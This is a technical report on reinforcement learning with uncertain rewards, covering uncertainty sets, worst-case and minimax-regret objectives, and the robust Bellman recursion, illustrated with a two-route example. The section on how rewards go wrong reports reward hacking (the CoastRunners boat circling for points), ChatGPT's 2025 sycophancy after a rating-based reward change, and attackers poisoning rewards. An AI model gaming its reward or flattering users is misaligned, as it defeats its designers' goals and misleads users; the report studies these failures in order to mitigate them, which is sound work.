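# Robust reinforcement learning under reward uncertainty with structured uncertainty sets

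## Rewards, policies and the worst-case return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. A designer supplies the reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and standard methods assume this function is correct. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a set of reward functions, any of which might be the true one, and the agent looks for the behaviour whose lowest total reward across the set is as high as possible.

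*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes robust reinforcement learning more broadly, to include uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions. Most of the literature has focused on that kind of uncertainty, according to Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. In this report, the environment's dynamics are fixed and only the reward is uncertain, which makes the mathematics much simpler because of how the return is defined.

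### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition kernel P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The transition kernel gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. One also needs a distribution μ over starting states.

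The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its original value. A constant reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon.

A stationary policy π gives, for each state, a probability π(a | s) for each action, and these probabilities do not change with time. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

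J(π, R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The value function V(s) is the same sum for a run that starts in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the sum for a run that starts in s with action a and follows π from then on, so that

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

and V(s) is the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. When the reward is known, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is optimal from every state at once.

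### The return as an inner product

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The values of d sum to 1/(1−γ) over all pairs. Chen and colleagues multiply d by 1−γ, which makes it a probability distribution, whereas Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave it unnormalised, as here.

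Now take the reward at a single time t. Its expected value is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times the reward there. Multiply by γ^t, add over all t, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The result is

J(π, R) = Σ_(s,a) d(s, a) R(s, a) = ⟨R, d⟩,

the inner product of reward and occupancy. Computing a return therefore takes two separate steps, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit: one goes from the policy to its occupancy measure without any use of the reward, and the other is linear in the reward.

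All the later theory depends on this linearity. If the true reward is R + u, where u is the error, a fixed policy's return changes by exactly ⟨u, d⟩, because the error leaves d unchanged. An error of 0.1 at a state-action pair with nine discounted visits changes the return by 0.9, while the same error at a pair the policy never reaches has no effect. Errors in the transition kernel are harder to handle because they alter d itself. Gadot and colleagues compare them to a butterfly effect, in which a small deviation at one state has unpredictable consequences at another.

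The return is not linear in the policy, because the chance of reaching a state several steps ahead involves products of action probabilities. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) therefore changes variables from the policy π to its occupancy measure d, in which the return is linear. Karwowski and colleagues state that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions), which is the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for a known reward is thus a linear programme, and at least one solution is at a corner of the polytope. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. Where that total is zero, any choice of action will do.

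### Two routes

In the example used throughout, the agent begins in a start state, where the reward is known to be 0. It moves to state A with probability x and otherwise to state B, and then stays in that state forever. The agent is given a nominal reward function R0, which assigns 1 per step in A and 0.9 per step in B. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The agent spends step 0 in the start state, which gives that state an occupancy of 1. From step 1 onwards it sits in A or B, and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the occupancies are 9x for A and 9(1−x) for B. The three add up to 10, as they must. The nominal return is

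9x · 1 + 9(1−x) · 0.9 = 8.1 + 0.9x.

It is highest at x = 1, where the agent always goes to A and earns 9, slightly more than the 8.1 that B would have given.

Policy gradient methods reach this answer in small steps. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the term direct parameterisation for the form that adjusts the action probabilities themselves. The slope of the return with respect to π(a | s) is then d(s) Q(s, a), where d(s) is the total occupancy of state s. (Their formula has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) because they normalise d to sum to 1.) The rule shifts probability towards actions with high Q-values, fastest in states the policy visits often. After each step, a projection restores valid probabilities. The softmax parameterisation needs no projection because it makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential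 of a free parameter.

In the example, the start state has occupancy 1, and the Q-values are 9 for going to A and 8.1 for going to B. The slope of the return in x is therefore 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. With a step size of 0.2, x goes from 0.5 to 0.68, then 0.86, then 1.04, which the projection cuts back to 1.

### How a reward comes to be wrong

A hand-written reward usually only approximates what its designer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, the developers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) recounts that the agent instead learned to go round in circles, hitting the same green blocks repeatedly. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

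When a goal is too vague to write down, developers often fit a reward to people's judgements. This introduces errors, because the judgements are few and do not always match what the developers care about. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, given in *expanding on sycophancy*, was that the changes in that update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in check. Karwowski and colleagues worry more generally that even a learned reward that is accurate on its training data may mislead, because optimising it carries the agent towards behaviour that the data did not cover.

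Rewards can also be noisy. Gadot and colleagues model this in a small simulation, where the agent prepares for R0 but is tested on rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution around R0, with errors that are correlated across entries. Someone may also tamper with the rewards. Gadot and colleagues cite Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) on an attacker who alters the reward, within a fixed budget, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose. In the two-route example, the attacker would need only a small change, since lowering the reported reward in A by more than 0.1 per step sends the agent to B.

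Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a wrong reward eventually lowers the true return. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and trained agents on blends of the two. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which covered gridworlds, random decision processes and trees, the true return began to fall at some point as the agent optimised the blend harder. Because the rewards were synthetic, the figure is weak evidence of how often designers' own rewards fail, but it is high enough that the failure is hard to dismiss as a curiosity.

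### The max-min objective

Write U for the uncertainty set, the set of reward functions against which the policy must perform well. The robust return of a policy is its return under the worst member of U, and the reward-robust problem is to make that as large as possible:

max over π of min over R in U of ⟨R, d⟩.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form. If U contains only R0, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. A common interpretation of the formula is a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary who knows the policy picks the reward. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) calls the permitted amount of change the adversary's budget. The adversary is a device for computing a guarantee, so this interpretation is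 useful even when nobody is hostile.

Suppose that in the two-route example one unknown quantity t, somewhere between −1 and 1, moves both rewards. A pays 1 − 0.4t per step and B pays 0.9 + 0.1t, so R0 sits in the middle at t = 0. The return of a policy is then

8.1 + 0.9x + t(0.9 − 4.5x).

The nominal optimum x = 1 earns 9 if R0 is right, but 5.4 if t = 1. Always going to B does worst at t = −1, where it earns 7.2. At x = 0.2 the bracket is zero, so the return is 8.28 for every t, which is the best robust return available. The agent gives up 0.72 of nominal return and raises its guaranteed return from 5.4 to 8.28. The robust optimum is a mixture of the two routes, which an agent with a known reward never needs. A and B cannot both take their worst values at once. Sets with this property are called coupled sets, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*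 (2026) relies on the same property to keep the worst case from becoming too pessimistic.

An alternative is to put a probability distribution on the possible rewards and maximise the average return. Because the return ⟨R, d⟩ is linear in R, its average equals the inner product of the average reward with d, so the agent is solving an ordinary problem with a single reward. If t is distributed symmetrically around zero, the average reward is R0 and the agent picks x = 1, as it would with no uncertainty, however widely t varies. The agent would face a different problem if it could observe t during a run and adapt. Domain randomisation, a common practical method that varies the reward during training, also maximises an average return, and Gadot and colleagues use it as a baseline.

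Averaging can still be the right choice. If t is nearly always close to 0, the robust agent gives up 0.72 of return for protection it hardly ever needs. The max-min objective requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can defend a particular distribution, but its answer depends heavily on the edges of U, which somebody has to choose.

Risk aversion differs from robustness. Ashlag and colleagues separate uncertainty about the parameters of the decision process, which robust methods address, from the chance in how a run unfolds once those parameters are fixed. A risk-averse agent tries to avoid unlucky runs. It might maximise the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return over, say, the worst 5 per cent of runs. In the two-route example, a risk-averse agent that trusts R0 goes straight to A, where it earns 9 with certainty, but it has no protection if R0 is wrong.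 The robust policy introduces chance. At t = 1, one run in five ends up in A and earns 5.4, while the others earn 9. Its guarantee of 8.28 is an average over runs, so a single run can earn less. Gadot and colleagues also report a conditional value-at-risk, but they take it over a sample of reward functions, so theirs measures robustness to the reward.

### Measuring the size of an error

To specify an uncertainty set one usually fixes how far the true reward may lie from R0, and for that one needs a measure of distance. The L_p norm of a list of numbers v is

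‖v‖_p = (Σ_i |v_i|^p)^(1/p), for p from 1 upwards.

As p grows without limit, the Lp norm approaches the largest absolute entry, which defines the L∞ norm. If the reward is off by 0.3 in A and by 0.4 in B, the error has an L1 norm of 0.7, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. The ball of radius α around R0 contains every reward function R with ‖R − R0‖_p ≤ α. With two uncertain rewards, the ball is a diamond for p = 1, a disc for p = 2 and a square for p = ∞. For α = 0.45, a reward function with the error above lies inside the square but outside the diamond and the disc.

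All these balls are convex, which means that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The two reward functions at t = 1 and t = −1 do not form a convex set, since R0 lies halfway between them and is missing. Adding the line between them does not change the robust return, because the return of a fixed policy changes linearly along the line and is therefore lowest at one of the ends. One can therefore assume convexity without changing the worst-case return. Liu and colleagues also assume that the set is compact (closed and bounded), so that a worst member exists.

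Each exponent p has a dual exponent q, fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of 2 is 2, the dual of 3 is 1.5, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. The pairing answers a concrete question: given weights w, how large can ⟨u, w⟩ become if the L_p norm of u is at most α? By Hölder's inequality the answer is α‖w‖_q. With w = (3, 4) and α = 1:

| Limit on u | Best choice of u | Largest ⟨u, w⟩ | Norm of w that gives it |
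|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 1 | (0, 1) | 4 | L∞ |
| L2 norm at most 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | L2 |
| L∞ norm at most 1 | (1, 1) | 7 | L1 |

If only the total of u's entries is limited, the weighted sum w·u is largest when the whole total goes to the entry with the largest weight. With a separate limit on each entry, every entry can go to its maximum. When w is a policy's occupancy measure and u is the amount by which the true reward falls short of R0, the largest value of w·u is the most that an error of size α can reduce that policy's return.

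## Uncertainty sets that tie rewards together

The radius of an uncertainty set limits the total error in the reward, and the set's shape determines which rewards can be wrong at the same time. The shape often matters more for the agent than the radius.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

Let U_(s,a) be the set of values that the reward of action a in state s may take. An uncertainty set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of these sets:

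U = ×_(s,a) U_(s,a).

In other words, any combination of permitted entries makes a permitted reward function. The set is s-rectangular if

U = ×_s U_s,

where each U_s contains vectors with one entry per action. Gadot and colleagues use these definitions for rewards, and Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, use the same ones for transition kernels. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The converse fails when, for example, two actions in one state share a limit on their total error. A coupled set is one that is not s-rectangular, so an error in one state restricts the errors possible in another.

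U is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two reward functions in U and any state, U also contains the reward function that equals the first in that state and the second in all other states.

In the two-route example the start state's reward is certain, so a reward function is a point in the plane, with A's reward on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The nominal reward is the point (1, 0.9). With radius 0.5, the L2 ball is a disc around that point. The L1 ball is a diamond inside the disc, with corners at (0.5, 0.9), (1.5, 0.9), (1, 0.4) and (1, 1.4). The L∞ ball is a square around the disc, in which A's reward can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and B's anything from 0.4 to 1.4.

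Splicing (0.5, 0.9), where only A is bad, with (1, 0.4), where only B is bad, gives (0.5, 0.4). The error at this point has an L1 norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 0.71, so the point lies outside both the diamond and the disc, and these two sets are coupled. The point is a corner of the square, and splicing any other two points in the square also gives a point in the square. The largest error is at most α exactly when each error is at most α, so any L∞ ball is a product of intervals and therefore (s,a)-rectangular. This means that a norm over the whole reward table doesn't necessarily couple the rewards. Gadot and colleagues call norm balls over the whole table non-rectangular and list p = ∞ among their coupled sets, which is wrong for p = ∞.

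A set can also be coupled without benefiting the agent. Suppose the rewards in A and B both fall by the same unknown amount, between 0 and 0.5. The set is then a diagonal line from (1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.4), which fails the splice test. But A and B both take their worst values at its lower end, so every policy has the same robust return as under independent errors. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a similar result for transition kernels whose rows all mix a few shared uncertain distributions. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst-case return of a stationary policy is the same as if each state-action pair could vary independently. In the two-route example, coupling helps only if no member of the set (or mixture of members) gives A and B their worst values at once.

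### Six ways to specify a set

The table below lists the common shapes of uncertainty sets, where u = R − R0 is the reward error. The first four rows use a norm to limit either the error or the feature weights that produce it.

| Set | Condition | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lp ball | ‖u‖_p ≤ α | An exponent and one radius |
| Weighted ball | ‖u‖_(w,p) ≤ α | Also a positive weight for each state-action pair |
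| Ellipsoid | uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u ≤ α² | A covariance matrix Σ of the reward errors |
| Linear features | u = Φv, with vᵀ M⁻¹ v ≤ α² | Features Φ and a small matrix M for their weights |
| Polytope | C R ≥ b | A list of linear constraints on the reward |
| Cap | u differs from 0 in at most D states | A range for each state and the number D |

The Lp ball requires the least information to specify, which Gadot and colleagues consider an advantage when someone has to learn the set from data. Choosing the exponent p means guessing the pattern of errors. A small p suits a reward table that is mostly right with a few bad entries, and a large p suits one that is slightly off everywhere. Radii at different exponents are not comparable. If each of 400 entries may be off by 0.1, an L2 ball needs a radius of 0.1 × √400 = 2 to cover the case where all of them are, and a ball of that size also allows a single entry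 to be off by 2.

### Weights, covariances and features

A plain ball treats every entry as equally reliable. A weighted norm drops this assumption:

‖u‖_(w,p) = (Σ_(s,a) w(s,a) · |u(s,a)|^p)^(1/p).

Entries we trust more get larger weights. With p = 2, α = 0.5 and weights of 4 for A and 1 for B, the disc shrinks to an ellipse in which A's reward can be off by at most 0.25 and B's by at most 0.5. The weights might be based on the number of labels used to estimate each entry.

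Every weight must be positive. An entry with weight zero adds nothing to the norm, so the adversary can lower that reward without limit, and any policy that visits the state-action pair has a robust return of −∞. Gadot and colleagues therefore assume positive weights throughout. A designer who doesn't know a reward might give it weight zero, and the resulting agent would avoid that state-action pair no matter how much other reward it gave up. The set should leave out any reward that is certain, such as the zero reward in the start state.

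An ellipsoid can represent correlated errors, which weights alone can't, through the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is diagonal, the ellipsoid reduces to a weighted L2 ball whose weights are one over the variances. For a policy with occupancy d, an error in the ellipsoid can lower the return by at most α√(dᵀΣd), which is α times the standard deviation of the return. Suppose the errors in A and B each have standard deviation 0.2, and let α = 1. An agent that always goes to A loses at most 1.8, whatever the correlation. An agent that picks each route half the time loses at most 1.71 if the correlation is 0.8, but only 0.57 if it is −0.8, because an overestimate of one route then tends to come with an underestimate of the other.

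Ellipsoidal uncertainty sets have a statistical justification. Li and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the smallest possible confidence sets for transition kernels are ellipsoids around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which are not rectangular. Rewards fitted by ordinary regression also have ellipsoidal confidence regions. Assuming independence between states is mostly a convenience for the algorithm, and I know of no statistical argument for it when the estimates for different states come from shared data.

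However, a full covariance matrix for 1,000 state-action pairs has 500,500 separate entries, far too many to estimate from most datasets. Linear features reduce this number. If a delivery vehicle's reward is a weighted sum of speed, fuel use and wear, then three weights determine the reward on every road, and M has only six separate entries. The set couples any two states that share a feature. The line in the previous section, where the reward is 1 − 0.4t in A and 0.9 + 0.1t in B, is a case with a single feature, whose value is −0.4 in A and 0.1 in B. The true reward may depend on something nobody listed as a feature, in which case the set won't contain it at any radius.

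### Constraints from a person, and minimax regret

People find it hard to state a covariance but can often answer comparisons. The answer to "Is a step in A worth at least 0.8?" bounds one entry of R. The answer to "Is this whole run better than that one?" gives a linear constraint, because it compares two discounted sums that are both linear in R. Each answer rules out some reward functions, and the remaining set is a polytope if it is bounded. The set is coupled if an answer jointly constrains the rewards of several states and the other answers don't already imply that constraint. A single mistaken answer can rule out the true reward, so the constraints need some slack if the person is unsure.

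The worst-case return over a polytope is cheap to optimise. If the set is a finite list of reward functions R_1, …, R_K, Grand-Clément writes the problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures: maximise z subject to z ≤ ⟨R_i, d⟩ for every i. The same programme covers a polytope with those corners. If the polytope comes as constraints C R ≥ b instead, linear programming duality replaces the adversary's minimum by a maximum,

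min {⟨R, d⟩ : C R ≥ b} = max {bᵀλ : Cᵀλ = d, λ ≥ 0},

and the agent can then choose d and λ together in one linear programme, without listing any corners.

The worst-case return is not the only sensible criterion for such a set. The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the return it misses compared with the best policy for that R:

regret(π, R) = max over π′ of ⟨R, d_π′⟩ − ⟨R, d_π⟩.

A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over U. Regan and Boutilier (2009 to 2011) used this criterion for decision processes with imprecisely specified rewards, and Xu and Mannor (2009) studied the same regret under the name "parametric regret".

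On the same line, with t between −1 and 1, always going to A earns 12.6 at t = −1 and always going to B earns 7.2, so a policy that goes to A with probability x has a regret of 5.4(1−x). At t = 1, A earns 5.4 and B earns 9, so the regret is 3.6x. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at x = 0.6.

| Probability of A | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.20 | 5.40 |
| 0.2 (best worst-case return) | 8.28 | 4.32 |
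| 0.6 (minimax regret) | 6.84 | 2.16 |
| 1 (nominal optimum) | 5.40 | 3.60 |

The max-min agent focuses on the possibility that A is bad, because its return is lowest in that case. Minimax regret also counts the 12.6 that an agent gives up by avoiding A when A is good. The right criterion depends on the consequences of a low return. If falling below some level would be a disaster, the guarantee of 8.28 matters more than whether a policy with a return of 6.84 came close to the best available.

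Regret has a clearer advantage when the agent can ask questions. Suppose it asks whether A's reward is at least as high as B's. If the answer is yes, then t ≤ 0.2 and always going to A has no regret; if it is no, then t > 0.2 and always going to B has no regret. Either answer therefore reduces the largest regret from 2.16 to zero. The best worst-case return stays at 8.28 after either answer, because t = 0.2, where both routes give a reward of 0.92, is on the boundary of both remaining sets. An agent that chose its questions to improve worst-case return would therefore have no reason to ask this one.

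Minimax regret is harder to compute than the max-min criterion. For a fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of R, so it is convex in R, and the adversary has to maximise it. The maximum lies at a corner of the polytope, but a local search can stop at the wrong corner, and the duality step above doesn't apply because it needs a linear objective. If there are few corners, one can solve an ordinary decision process for each and put the results in a linear programme, but separate bounds on only 20 rewards give 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. Rectangular sets don't remove the difficulty, because the worst case still depends on the policy. Over the square of radius 0.5, the worst case for an agent that favours A is a low reward for A and a high reward for B, and the reverse holds for an agent that favours B. The minimax-regret policy therefore mixes, with x = 0.55, while the max-min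 policy goes to A.

### Caps on how many states are wrong

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from a rectangular set and limit the number of states that may depart from their nominal values. For rewards alone, their set is

U_D = {R : R(s,·) is in U_s for every s, and R(s,·) ≠ R0(s,·) for at most D states}.

When D = 0, the set contains only the nominal reward, and when D equals the number of states, the cap has no effect. The reason for the cap is that if each state's reward has a small, independent chance of being wrong, they are unlikely to all be wrong together.

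In the two-route example, with errors of up to 0.5 in each state and D = 1, the set is a cross formed by a horizontal and a vertical line segment through (1, 0.9). The cross isn't convex, and adding the straight lines between its points gives the L1 diamond of radius 0.5. This doesn't change any robust return, so the max-min agent faces the same problem with either set.

Finding the worst member of U_D for a given policy is easy when only rewards are uncertain. For each state, one computes the most that an error in its reward could reduce the return. The worst member has errors in the D states with the largest losses. Mannor and colleagues prove that the full problem, including the search for the best policy, takes polynomial time if one can minimise linear functions over each U_s efficiently. With uncertain transition kernels, the problem is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm exists unless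 P = NP), even when each U_s is a line segment.

Mannor and colleagues also study an adaptive version, in which the adversary decides during the run. The cap D now limits the number of time steps with a deviation, and the agent sees each deviation after it has acted. If an action may lead to either of two states and D = 1, the adaptive adversary can alter whichever state the agent reaches, while the fixed adversary has to pick one in advance. This version can be solved by adding the number of deviations the adversary has left to the state and working backwards from the last step. At each step the adversary either leaves the parameters alone or uses one deviation, whichever is worse for the agent. This is efficient even with uncertain kernels, but it depends on the agent noticing deviations. They suggest a storm on a helicopter route as a deviation the agent would notice. An agent that gets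 its rewards from a mistaken reward model has no signal that a deviation has occurred.

In 2016 the same three researchers generalised the cap to k-rectangular sets. In Grand-Clément's account, which is for transition kernels, a set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, learning the parameters of some other states can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the group, whatever those parameters turn out to be. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because knowing one state's parameters never restricts another's. A cap of D deviations has k of at most D + 1, because only the number of deviations that have already occurred matters. The agent only has to remember which of the k sets applies, so the state space grows by a factor of at most k.

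The definition excludes the norm balls. If the true reward lies in the disc and A's error is u, then B's error is at most √(0.25 − u²). This bound differs for each size of u, so B's error has infinitely many possible ranges and no finite k is large enough. Grand-Clément lists other limits: the agent must observe the realised parameters, some simple sets are k-rectangular only for very large k, and it is unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons, where states recur.

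### Choosing the radius

The effect of the radius is easiest to see with the disc. By the dual-norm rule, a policy that goes to A with probability x has a robust return of

8.1 + 0.9x − 9α√(x² + (1−x)²),

and maximising over x gives the following policies.

| Radius α | Probability of A | Nominal return | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 8.72 | 7.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 8.61 | 5.40 |
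| 1.0 | 0.54 | 8.58 | 2.20 |

Up to α = 0.1, the robust agent behaves exactly like the nominal one, because the adversary can lower A's reward by no more than A's lead over B, and a detour gains nothing. A radius that is too small may therefore change nothing, and it also voids the guarantee. If the designer chose α = 0.2 but A's true reward is 0.5 per step, the robust agent earns 5.62, which is less than the guaranteed 7.36 but more than the nominal agent's 4.50. A set that excludes the true reward can thus still provide some protection, but the amount can't be known in advance.

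In the table, the nominal return hardly falls when the radius is too large, because the agent has no safe alternative. If a third route gave a certain reward of 0.6 per step, or 5.4 in total, the agent would ignore it for α below 0.5 and always take it for α above 0.5, even though the return under R0 is 9 in A and 8.1 in B. Real problems usually contain a safe option like this, such as standing still, and an agent with too large an uncertainty set will choose it.

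If the errors are roughly Gaussian with covariance Σ, the appropriate radius α for the ellipsoid depends on the desired guarantee. For the ellipsoid to contain the true reward with 95 per cent probability, α must be 2.45 with two uncertain rewards and 11.15 with a hundred. A designer who only wants the chosen policy's return to exceed its guaranteed value with 95 per cent probability can use α = 1.645 for any number of rewards, because the return is a single Gaussian quantity. This smaller radius is valid if the Gaussian describes the remaining uncertainty about the true reward given R0. If it describes only the noise in the estimate R0, 1.645 is no longer safe, because the agent will tend to pick policies whose rewards the noise has inflated.

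For caps, Mannor and colleagues give an explicit formula. If states deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number that deviate is no more than

m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = log(1/δ).

With 100 states, a 5 per cent chance of error in each and δ = 0.05, this comes to 11.6, so a cap of 11 is enough. The exact binomial calculation gives 9. Both figures rely on errors being independent across states, which fails if one faulty sensor or one misunderstanding by the designer affects many states.

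Without probabilities, the remaining method is to train at several radii and compare the results. Mannor and colleagues did this for a shop that orders stock over 100 days and sometimes faces a rush of 20 customers at once. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of three rush probabilities. A budget near the expected number of rushes did about as well as a policy designed with knowledge of the rush probability, while budgets of zero and of one rush per day did worse. A rush changes the transitions as well as the rewards, so the experiment supports intermediate budgets in general more than any particular set of rewards.

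In a simulation with correlated Gaussian reward errors, Gadot and colleagues compared an L2 ball over the whole reward table with an s-rectangular set that had the same radius in every state. They varied the radius and tested each trained policy on 1,000 sampled reward functions. The coupled L2 ball gave a better average over the worst 5 per cent of samples and was less sensitive to a badly chosen radius. Varying the radius matters because the rectangular set is much larger at the same radius α, so a comparison at any single radius mixes the effects of shape and size. Such a test requires plausible true rewards, and a designer who has these already knows a good deal about the errors. Gadot and colleagues leave the harder task of inferring the radius from the agent's own trajectories to future work.

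## How coupling changes the problem

The standard method for solving a decision process computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This still works with uncertain rewards if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. If the set is coupled, the method still converges, but to the solution for a larger uncertainty set.

### The robust Bellman recursion

With a known reward, a policy's value function satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces the values by the right-hand side of this equation. The robust version adds a minimum over the uncertainty set to each update. For a policy π, the robust Bellman operator T turns a value function v into

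(T v)(s) = min over R in U of Σ_a π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

To search for the best policy at the same time, one maximises over the action probabilities in state s, outside the minimum. With or without this maximisation, the update is a contraction, meaning that if two value functions differ by at most ε in every state, their updates differ by at most γε. Repeating either update therefore converges to its single fixed point from any starting guess.

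In the two-route example with the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 0.9), the lowest reward in A is 0.5. The value of A therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and on towards 5, the solution of v = 0.5 + 0.9v. The value of B tends to 4 in the same way. The start state is worth 0.9 × (5x + 4(1−x)) = 3.6 + 0.9x, which reaches its maximum of 4.5 at x = 1.

This is correct for an s-rectangular set. With a known transition kernel, the adversary's choice affects only the term R(s, a), so the worst row of rewards in state s minimises Σ_a π(a | s) R(s, a), whatever v is. Combining the worst rows of all the states gives one reward function, R_w. If U is s-rectangular, R_w belongs to U, and T is the ordinary Bellman operator for R_w. Its fixed point is therefore the policy's value function under R_w. No other member of U gives a lower value in any state, because R_w has the lowest expected reward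 in every state.

The maximising operator works for a similar reason. Let v* be its fixed point. A policy whose action probabilities attain the maximum at v* in every state has worst-case value v*. Applying any other policy's operator to v* cannot raise it in any state, and repeated application converges to that policy's worst-case value, which is therefore no higher than v* in any state. The first policy therefore has the best worst-case value from every starting state.

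### What the recursion computes on a coupled set

The argument above needs rectangularity to ensure that R_w belongs to U. If U is coupled, R_w may lie outside it. Gadot and colleagues prove in three steps that the recursion then returns the value for the rectangular hull of U, which is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U.

1. For each state s, let U_s contain every row of rewards that s has in some member of U. An s-rectangular set that contains U must contain all these rows and hence all their combinations, so the hull is the product of the sets U_s.
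2. The update in state s uses only the row R(s, ·). That row ranges over U_s when R ranges over U, and over the same U_s when R ranges over the hull. The minimum is the same in both cases, so U and its hull define the same operator.
3. A contraction has only one fixed point. For the hull, which is s-rectangular, this is the worst-case value function, so the recursion on U returns the hull's value.

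The same steps apply with the maximum over policies in front.

In the two-route example, the hull of the disc of radius 0.5 is the square around it. The recursion on the disc again selects x = 1, with a return of 4.5, but the policy with x ≈ 0.57 has a robust return of 5.4 on the disc. The recursion gives that policy a return of only 4.11 because it uses rewards of (0.5, 0.4), which lie outside the disc. Its result for x = 1 is correct, since an agent that always goes to A receives only one uncertain reward, but it selects the wrong policy because it underestimates the returns of the alternatives.

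The error can also shift the agent's choice in the opposite direction. On the line where the reward is 1 − 0.4t at A and 0.9 + 0.1t at B, the hull is a rectangle with its lowest corner at (0.6, 0.8). The recursion yields a policy that always goes to B and a value of 7.2, although going to A one time in five guarantees 8.28.

Because the hull contains U, the worst case over the hull is never better than the worst case over U. The recursion therefore produces a policy with a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be lower than the policy's true worst case. The computation doesn't show whether this has happened, since the operator contracts at the same rate whether or not the set is coupled.

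The gap can grow with the number of states. If a policy divides its visits equally among n states, with one action in each, and U is an L2 ball, the hull overstates the possible loss by a factor of √n. With 100 states, the recursion assumes ten times the loss that the ball allows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for sets of transition kernels, the share of the hull's volume that the ball fills shrinks exponentially as states are added. A disc fills 79 per cent of its square, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25 per cent of its cube. Volume is a rough guide, though, because the worst-case loss over the cube depends only on its worst corner, which is √n times as far from the nominal reward as the surface of the ball.

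A better update would not be enough to repair the recursion, because on a coupled set the best action in a state can depend on where the agent might have started. In an example from Grand-Clément, only the first reward counts, and an unknown t between 0 and 1 affects the rewards in two states. The only sensible action in the first state gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in the second state should take the safe action, because the risky one may give −1. An agent that is equally likely to start in either state should take the risky action half the time when it starts in the second, because that action's reward is high exactly when the first state's reward is low. This guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always taking the safe action guarantees only 0.

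If this second agent reaches the second state and re-solves the problem from there, it will switch to the safe action and lose the hedge. Li and colleagues describe the same time inconsistency for non-rectangular kernel sets, which is why such problems have no Bellman-type equation.

### A policy without memory is enough

If the recursion fails, the best policy might conceivably need to remember the past. With a known transition kernel it does not, and the reason lies in the occupancy measure. For any policy, with or without memory, the occupancies satisfy a flow equation in every state s′:

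Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_(s,a) P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

The left side is the total occupancy of s′. The right side splits it into visits at step 0 and visits that arrive from another state-action pair. The latter carry an extra factor of γ because they occur one step after that pair.

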